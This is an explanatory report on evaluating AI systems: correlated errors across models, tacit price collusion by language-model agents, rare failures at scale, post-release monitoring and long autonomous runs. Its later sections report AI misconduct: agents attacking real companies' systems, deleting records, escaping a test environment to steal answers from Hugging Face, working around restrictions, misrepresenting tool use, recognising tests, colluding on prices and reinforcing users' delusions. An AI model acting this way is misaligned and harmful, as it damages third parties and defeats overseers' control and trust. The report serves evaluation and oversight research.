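Models might also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They covered more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. They compared answers by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request was 0.71–0.82, and some answers shared whole phrases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

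Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found the evidence weaker than it seemed. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and format, which makes them look alike. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20–32% had similarity scores above 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers similar. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, but they acknowledge that it isn't a matched baseline.

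Some of the effect remained, since the original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time still involved a river, though the rest were more varied than Jiang and colleagues had suggested. Neither study collected answers from people, who may also often compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the question is open, and found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

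A hospital that asks five models what could go wrong with its AI assistant might get nearly the same list five times, and any risk missing from all five would be left out of its risk matrix.

### High prices without an agreement

Models that behave alike can do harm even if each one does its job well. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, couldn't communicate, and were told to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told them to cooperate, yet prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers added a sentence about avoiding a price war to one agent's notes, that agent set higher prices, which suggests that expecting retaliation was part of the cause. Later runs with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

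Competition law generally treats high prices as collusion only when there is an agreement, and there was none here. Testing one agent would show only that it pursues profit as instructed.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found that mixing models from different companies made no significant difference, on average, to how hard they competed. However, a market with one model from each of the four companies tested was less collusive than the average single-model market. The study put inexpensive models in markets of four firms and measured how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards what a monopolist would earn (100%). Markets run entirely by Claude reached 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT markets made no such gain, because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers.

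Other kinds of difference seem to matter more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two patient agents built on DeepSeek-R1 raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's prices. When a large model was paired with a smaller one, the increase was still 21%, with the larger model leading and the smaller following. A regulator who counts suppliers could therefore miss the differences that keep prices down.

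Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it doesn't involve language models. Lee cites research on German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### The case for tolerating similarity

If one model is clearly the best, it makes sense for everyone to use it. Two models that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of questions, and nobody should want them to agree less if that means more errors.

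Even in hiring, the standard example, the harm from models failing alike is disputed. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. But in a second simulation, where each firm had one vacancy and applicants could choose among offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. Employers did best with the newest models, even though these were more alike than randomly chosen models.

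*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that, in its hiring model, monoculture seems to pose no serious risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical defence of monoculture, questions whether it makes some people more likely to be shut out everywhere.

These arguments work better for hiring than for safety checks. When every firm overlooks a good applicant, someone else gets the job, which offsets part of the loss, but nothing offsets the harm if every checker misses a dangerous reply.

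There is a stronger objection to mixing suppliers for safety's sake, which is that accuracy can matter more. If two checkers miss faults at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their misses have correlation *r*, then

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two checkers each miss 5% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, about 2.0% of faults get past both. Replacing one with a checker from another model family might cut the correlation to 0.26. But if the new checker misses 8% of faults, 1.9% still get past both, so the hospital gains almost nothing.

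The two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested 15 open models from five families on true and false statements. The study used simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. A model from a different supplier may be a better check, but the buyer has to measure how often the two models fail together to find out.

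### What a scheme could require

The easiest requirement to meet would be to publish results for each question. Benchmark operators such as MLCommons put the same prompts to many systems, so they could count joint failures without running new tests. They could replace each question with a code to keep the test secret, since counting joint failures only requires knowing which systems failed on which item. Goel and colleagues call for developers to release such data, and Kim and colleagues ask leaderboards to track correlations continuously.

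When a company uses one model to check or grade another, a certification scheme could require it to report how often both fail on the same case, measured using human labels for a sample of cases. The sample should include replies that every model passed, because looking only at disagreements would miss the mistakes the models share. The company should also disclose the base model behind each system, since a buyer could otherwise pay two vendors for nearly the same checker.

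A rule that only requires several suppliers would be easier to audit, but the results from Gorbett and Lee suggest it would often do little to prevent models from failing alike. It would make more sense as protection against one supplier's outage or faulty update.

Somebody also has to compare results across organisations. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but an audit at one employer can't identify applicants whom every employer rejects. A city agency or a large job site could identify them. The EU's AI Office is well placed to compare general-purpose models because it can demand confidential results from several makers. Competition authorities could check pricing agents by simulating markets with the mix of agents that firms use.

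The hospital can test this now by planting known faults in draft replies and counting how many get past all its checkers. If it plants 300 and at least one checker catches each of them, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the checkers jointly miss no more than about 1% of faults, at least of that kind. Confirming a rate as low as 0.0125%, the rate expected if the checkers fail independently, would take 24,000 planted faults with no joint miss.

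Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no answer key. The hospital gives two checkers a pair of opposing statements, such as that one dose is larger than another and that it is smaller, after making sure that exactly one is true. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both checkers accept both statements, they share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because the test can't distinguish two checkers that accept the false statement and reject the true one from two that are right.

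## Checking for harms that appear only with mass use

The hospital's assistant drafts two million replies a year. The model behind it might produce that many in three minutes across all the products that use it. In July, OpenAI said it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At that scale, a fault too rare for any ordinary test to find can happen every day. The model's influence on users can also matter to a whole country, even if it is too weak to notice in one conversation.

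### From a failure rate to a daily count

By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.03%. The expected number of failures is the rate times the number of uses, so at one billion queries a day the limit is

0.0003 × 1,000,000,000 = 300,000 failures a day.

To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need to run three billion tests without a failure, as many as the model's entire traffic over three days.

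A test can easily miss a fault that users will meet constantly. If a fault occurs with probability *p* per query, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests reveal it | Failures a day at one billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
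| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

A thousand failures a day may be tolerable if each is a clumsy sentence, but not if each is a wrong dose.

Mass use can also cause harm when no single reply is wrong. Suppose a chatbot makes its users one percentage point more likely to vote for some proposal. Someone grading its replies one at a time might not mark any as a failure, but if ten million voters use it, the proposal would gain about 100,000 votes.

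Copies of one model share nearly all of their mistakes, while different models share some. Copies also change together. A doctor who misremembers a dose endangers their own patients, but a faulty update can put the same mistake into every conversation on the same day. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Even sensible advice can cause trouble if enough copies give it at once. An assistant can safely send one worried patient to the nearest emergency department, but sending 5,000 there on the same evening could overwhelm it.

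### Why real use differs from the test

The limit of 300,000 assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real ones, and they seldom are. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that testers usually build an evaluation around a particular failure, so they learn little about how often it happens in ordinary use, or about failures they hadn't thought of. Models can also often recognise tests. GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of the items in traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

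Users also change what they do, bringing harder problems to a more capable model and asking about events that happened after the testers wrote their prompts. Some have conversations of more than 100 exchanges, whereas a benchmark such as AILuminate tests only one exchange at a time.

OpenAI looks for these harms by replaying real conversations with an unreleased model. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. AI graders count the bad replies to forecast how often they will occur after release. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real traffic.

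Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least that much between models, replaying predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, replaying was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

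The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. At a billion replies a day, the predicted rate would produce 17,000 cases daily and the observed rate 352,000. Most of the error seems to have come from imperfect simulation of the product's tools, and engineers can probably improve that simulation.

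Two limits are harder to remove. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and at a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 5,000 times a day. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and the API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. If the hospital's vendor uses the API, the forecast doesn't cover people like the hospital's patients.

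### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

For rarer failures, a developer can extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that queries which all get safe answers in a test aren't equally safe. One might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and another once in a billion. Their method uses the riskiest test queries to estimate how risky the worst query will be among many more:

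1. Collect a set of test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in real use.
2. Estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, *p*, the chance that a single response to it shows the bad behaviour. The tester can generate many responses and count, or read off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out very small probabilities.
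4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out *S*, the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line here.
5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in real use. This gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back into a probability.

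Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ and the tenth riskiest 10⁻⁴. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% shrinks the exponent from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%. Someone who sent the riskiest of the 100,000 queries 50 times would probably get the harmful answer at least once, even though an ordinary test of 1,000 queries would most likely have found nothing.

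The same forecasts give the chance that at least one of *n* responses goes wrong:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

Mass use can make at least one harm close to certain even if each query is nearly safe. If each of a million independent queries has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest query, including those from smaller test sets, the average error was about a factor of 50. Many of the probabilities were so tiny that even an error this large was small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they tended to err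 on the side of caution.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a problem that will probably never occur from one that will occur every day, but not to certify a rate. The experiments also extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries takes six. Jones and colleagues think the extrapolation would hold, but nobody has generated a billion queries to check. They also assumed that real queries resemble the test queries, but attackers have an incentive to send ones that don't.

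Later work has extended the idea but still relies on that assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to make reliable forecasts for the other 70%, though the set was less varied than its size suggests because it consisted of 309 questions, each worded 25 ways. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. Searching directly for the worst prompts can't replace forecasting because it can find a severe failure without showing how likely ordinary users are to encounter it, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains.

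All these methods depend on a grader recognising a behaviour in the model's output, so they can't predict how a patient will feel after six months of nightly conversations.

### What companies have found in real use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. There is some overlap between these groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

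The estimates for psychosis and suicide count ChatGPT users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI points out that mental illness exists in every society and would show up in any product with this many users. Detector errors can also greatly distort rates this low. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 would report a rate of 0.1% even if nobody were ill. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, but it gives no error rate for the detector.

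ChatGPT's replies to these people are a more direct measure of the risk. OpenAI says an update led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in recent traffic. It doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell whether hundreds or hundreds of thousands of bad replies remain.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify both sides of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe form was potential distortion of beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. In one group of severe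 cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and the users came back with more elaborate versions.

Rates varied widely around the average, depending on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The hospital should therefore ask for the rate in conversations about health. It also shouldn't rely on patient satisfaction scores to detect the problem, because users rated conversations with disempowerment potential higher than average.

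The study has several weaknesses, most of which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one company's product, and two of its four authors worked for that company. It measures the potential for harm, and the researchers found signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief in only 0.048% of conversations. That figure may be too low, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and tell it. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this overstates their agreement because, on a four-level scale, it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

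### The missing comparison group

The biggest weakness of both companies' figures is that they lack a comparison group. The harm AI is responsible for is the difference between the rate of harm among people who use it and the rate the same people would have had without it. Data from conversations can at best measure the first rate.

A rate of 0.076% could still match or improve on what people would have met without AI. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them might otherwise have found an internet forum that agreed more eagerly, and someone in distress at three in the morning might have had nobody to talk to. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which AI could substantially lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory when told to argue against it, and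 substantially raise that belief when told to argue for it. The benefit therefore depends on how the developer sets up the model.

A low rate of harm per conversation can be misleading because people may talk to a chatbot far more than to anyone else. Suppose a friend encourages a delusion in 1 conversation out of 200 and a chatbot does so in 1 out of 1,000. Someone who talks to the chatbot ten times as often as to the friend still gets twice as much encouragement from the chatbot. To show that a chatbot adds little harm, evaluators need to measure the rate per person over months, with and without AI.

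Surveys can't show whether AI use causes a harm. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people that found more loneliness among those who used AI as a friend, but lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI.

Random assignment deals with this problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the effect was still there two weeks after people went back to using AI. People who took the longer break also met more people in person. Most of them had used AI mainly for practical tasks, and during the break they took some of those tasks to other people. Checking for bad replies would not have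 revealed these effects. The result isn't conclusive, since participants knew which group they were in and the effect on loneliness was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.03).

A comparison group makes the danger of AI persuasion look smaller. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters across a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations. But the participants in such experiments have agreed to sit through a persuasive conversation.

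Velez and colleagues tested what happens when they haven't. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a tenth of the 0.36 that one openly persuasive conversation achieved in the same study. The chatbot found an opening in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw an argument. The overall effect is the extra share of people reached times the effect on those people:

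0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035.

Multiplying the effect of the open conversation by the number of users would have overestimated the influence on the population about tenfold. Converting a test result into a count requires knowing how often the tested situation occurs, for persuasion as well as for wrong doses.

An eight-week experiment with thousands of people was too small to rule out an effect that could decide a close election. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the quiet arguments shifted support in the intended direction by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Among ten million voters, that interval ranges from a loss of 160,000 votes to a gain of 370,000. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion seen in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. That is some evidence against a large effect,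 but a one-point shift would be nearly impossible to spot in an election result.

The experiment could also understate what a determined company might do. Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and didn't train it to persuade. Even so, users rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which suggests that a more forceful attempt would be easier to notice.

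### What to watch after release

No test before release can measure a change in a population, so somebody has to check afterwards. The most direct way is to grade a random sample of real conversations, but rare problems require large samples. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about eight cases, too few to tell whether an update had raised the rate by 50%. The 1.5 million conversations in Anthropic's study would contain about 1,140, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6% of its true value, ignoring classifier errors. Companies should also run the same graders before and after each update, as Williams and colleagues did, because otherwise the effect of a new grader can be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

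Incident reports cover what happens outside the conversation. A psychiatrist may learn that a patient stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice, while the company sees only that the patient stopped using the chatbot. Reports can reveal kinds of harm that monitors weren't looking for. They are a poor way to measure how common a harm is, because most harms go unreported and nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well.

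Outside researchers can do some of this without private data. Velez and colleagues suggest regularly sending a chatbot the same prompts and checking whether its answers change, which would suit a case like Grok's. OpenAI also tried its replay method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to help an independent auditor. But only the companies can say how often something happens in their own products, and OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share users' conversations with outsiders.

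The privacy objection to this monitoring is strong, because the conversations that matter most for safety are often the ones people would least like a stranger to read. As precautions, OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and Anthropic's researchers worked from AI-written summaries of groups of conversations.

These precautions make the results less informative. Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations, so they couldn't follow a person over time. OpenAI left out Temporary Chats, where people may well discuss what they most want to keep private. Studies with volunteers avoid much of this problem because participants can agree to let researchers follow them for months. However, people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

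The hospital is in a better position than most to check for these harms. Clinicians who already have access to patients' records can grade a random sample of replies and send the vendor only the totals. If they find no bad replies among 3,000, the upper limit on the rate is 0.1%, or 2,000 bad replies a year. The hospital can also introduce the assistant on a randomly chosen half of its wards first, and compare missed appointments, emergency visits and calls to the ward with those on the other half.

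## Checking how autonomous systems behave over long tasks

The hospital's matrix also has an empty row for errors that build up in unattended work. That row becomes important when the vendor offers to turn the assistant into an agent that would work alone over a weekend, because none of the vendor's 1,390 tests ran for nearly that long. On Friday evening a manager would give the agent the week's backlog of messages, with access to patient records and the booking system. By Monday morning it would have answered the messages, moved appointments and updated records.

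### How a long task differs from a question

An agent that works for 60 hours produces and reads more text than its model can process at once. The software around the model condenses the older text into a summary, which can omit an instruction such as "ask before cancelling an appointment". Li and colleagues point out that this happens without any attacker, and cite a real case in which a summary omitted a user's explicit instructions and the agent then took destructive actions that violated them. A chatbot that answers one short question rarely has this problem, because its instructions still fit alongside the question.

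The agent may also rely on its earlier mistakes in later work. If it matches a message to the wrong patient on Friday night and updates that patient's record, it will treat the record as fact on Sunday. The formula *pⁿ* for a task of *n* steps doesn't account for this because it assumes errors are independent.

Circumstances also change during the run. A doctor may discharge a patient, or a nurse may edit a record that the agent read an hour earlier. The agent causes some of the changes itself, since every appointment it moves affects which slots are left.

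The agent also acts on real systems. Staff can delete a bad draft before anyone sees it, but if the agent mistakenly tells a patient on Saturday that their Monday appointment is cancelled, the patient may not come, even if someone corrects the mistake on Sunday.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of long work is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

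1. Collect self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Where there are no reliable times, use estimates.
3. Run the agent six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all.
4. Look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them.
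5. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the time horizon, and *k* a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and *k* is 1. The model would then have an 80% chance of finishing a task of just under 7 hours, and a 99% chance only on a task of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A hospital that wants 99 jobs in 100 done properly therefore learns little from the headline figure.

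The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave an agent alone for 27 hours. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. The hospital's backlog is mostly thousands of short jobs, so the horizon is a poor guide even to whether the agent can do the work. The jobs still share one memory and one set of records, and the trouble from a long run would come from that sharing.

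When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by

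2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed an earlier METR dataset to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that models get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

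It is more doubtful that the figures carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but METR would expect a gap because it describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. Models' judgement also seems to lag. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

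All of this concerns ability. METR marks each run as a success or a failure, and apart from cheating, nothing the agent does along the way affects the horizon. A failed run counts the same whether the agent does no damage or deletes a database. A longer horizon probably increases the danger, because people give longer jobs and wider access to agents that can finish them. If the vendor says its agent "has a 27-hour time horizon", the hospital should take that as a reason to test the agent's conduct over long runs.

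### Why tests fall behind

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks longer than the horizon, and these are slow and expensive to make. Someone has to design a job that can't be split into independent pieces and that a program can mark, then pay professionals to spend days on it. In the January 2026 version of its tasks, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the resulting horizons were often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

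The new tasks extended that range, but it may soon be too short. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, 27 hours will become 270 in a year, and one person would need almost seven working weeks to attempt a single task once.

Testing an agent's conduct avoids part of this work, because testers can check whether it deletes records it shouldn't without knowing how long a person would take to do the same task. But they still need a simulated hospital that changes believably over several days, and a person or another model has to read through what the agent did during that time.

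### From one clean hour to a hundred

Suppose the vendor responds with 300 separate one-hour runs, none with a harmful action. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 1% an hour. If the rate is constant at *r* per hour, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* hours is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*.

With *r* at the 1% limit, the clean test is compatible with these risks:

| Length of run | Chance of at least one harmful action, up to |
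|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% |
| 8 hours | 8% |
| 27 hours | 24% |
| 62 hours (Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 8 a.m.) | 46% |
| 100 hours | 63% |

The true risk may be far smaller, but the vendor can't rule out a 63% risk over 100 hours, even with a test that sounds fairly thorough.

Even that figure depends on a constant rate of harm, which one-hour runs can't establish because they contain only first hours. The 300 runs limit the estimated chance of harm in the first hour, but not in any later hour. An agent might be perfectly safe for 20 hours, until its software first condenses its memory, and then have a 5% chance of doing harm in each later hour. It would pass every one-hour test but do harm in 98% of 100-hour runs. The rate could also fall over time. If an agent goes wrong only by misreading its instructions at the start, the risk over 100 hours is no higher than the risk in the first hour.

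To lower the limit for a 100-hour run to 1%, the tester needs about 30,000 hours without a failure. If the failure rate is constant, these can be 30,000 one-hour runs or 300 100-hour runs. But the longer runs are worth more because they test the later hours directly, so the tester doesn't have to assume that those hours resemble the first.

Testers can study the later hours of a long task in less time by saving a run at, say, hour 90 and restarting the agent from that point many times. Each restart takes only an hour, and the testers can change a detail of the situation to see whether the agent behaves differently. But all the restarts share the same first 90 hours, so 300 of them are closer to one long run examined in detail than to 300 long runs.

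### How conduct changes in a long run

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual shift away from its assigned goal over a long run. One concern is that instructions and safety training may have less effect as the text the agent is processing gets longer. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues (2026) in which the rate at which models refused harmful requests shifted by 30–70% once the text passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The rate can shift in either direction, so this is evidence that behaviour becomes unstable, not that it always becomes more dangerous. A refusal rate measured in a short test is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will refuse harmful requests 40 hours into a run.

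The most detailed account of how AI systems behave over long tasks comes from a set of accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, in which Claude models attacked real companies' systems. The models were given cybersecurity exercises with a fictional target and were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

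During one run, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that everything it reached was simulated, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model that hadn't been through the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Something in the earlier run had therefore skewed the model's reading of the evidence. It may not have been the run's length, because the fresh copies also lacked all of the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet access.

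Anthropic also restarted the models from points within the runs. Stronger evidence that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped unprompted in the original run when it identified its target as real, but it kept attacking in most of the alternative runs. A tester who had seen only the original run would have recorded that the model stops when it identifies a real target.

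The models pursued only the exercise they had been set, so this was not goal drift in the ordinary sense. If anything, most of them held to the exercise too firmly. A test that checks only whether an agent takes up some other goal would have passed all seven runs. The hospital also needs to know what the agent will do to finish the task. An agent told to clear the backlog by Monday might close messages it hasn't answered while still pursuing its goal. Anthropic has collected other examples that would worry a hospital, including agents that altered records or hid a code change, though not specifically in long runs.

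Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Each time, the newer models first stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real one.

### When tests reached the outside world

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the solutions to the test from its database. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its released products use in order to measure the models' maximum ability. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity.

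Anthropic then searched its own records and found the first three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The three incidents involved six runs, so someone who read 300 of the transcripts at random would have had little more than a 1% chance of seeing one of those runs. The fourth incident, from January, went undiscovered until August, when Anthropic was gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. In one incident, the model mistook a real company for the fictional target because their names were similar, then downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

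Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything, but its next report weakens that reassurance a little. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude got round restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), the tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, and in most cases Claude couldn't finish the job as set and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. These cases were much milder than the earlier ones, and Anthropic found that they had minimal real-world impact. But the hospital has to worry about an agent that tries to get round its booking system when a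 request is refused.

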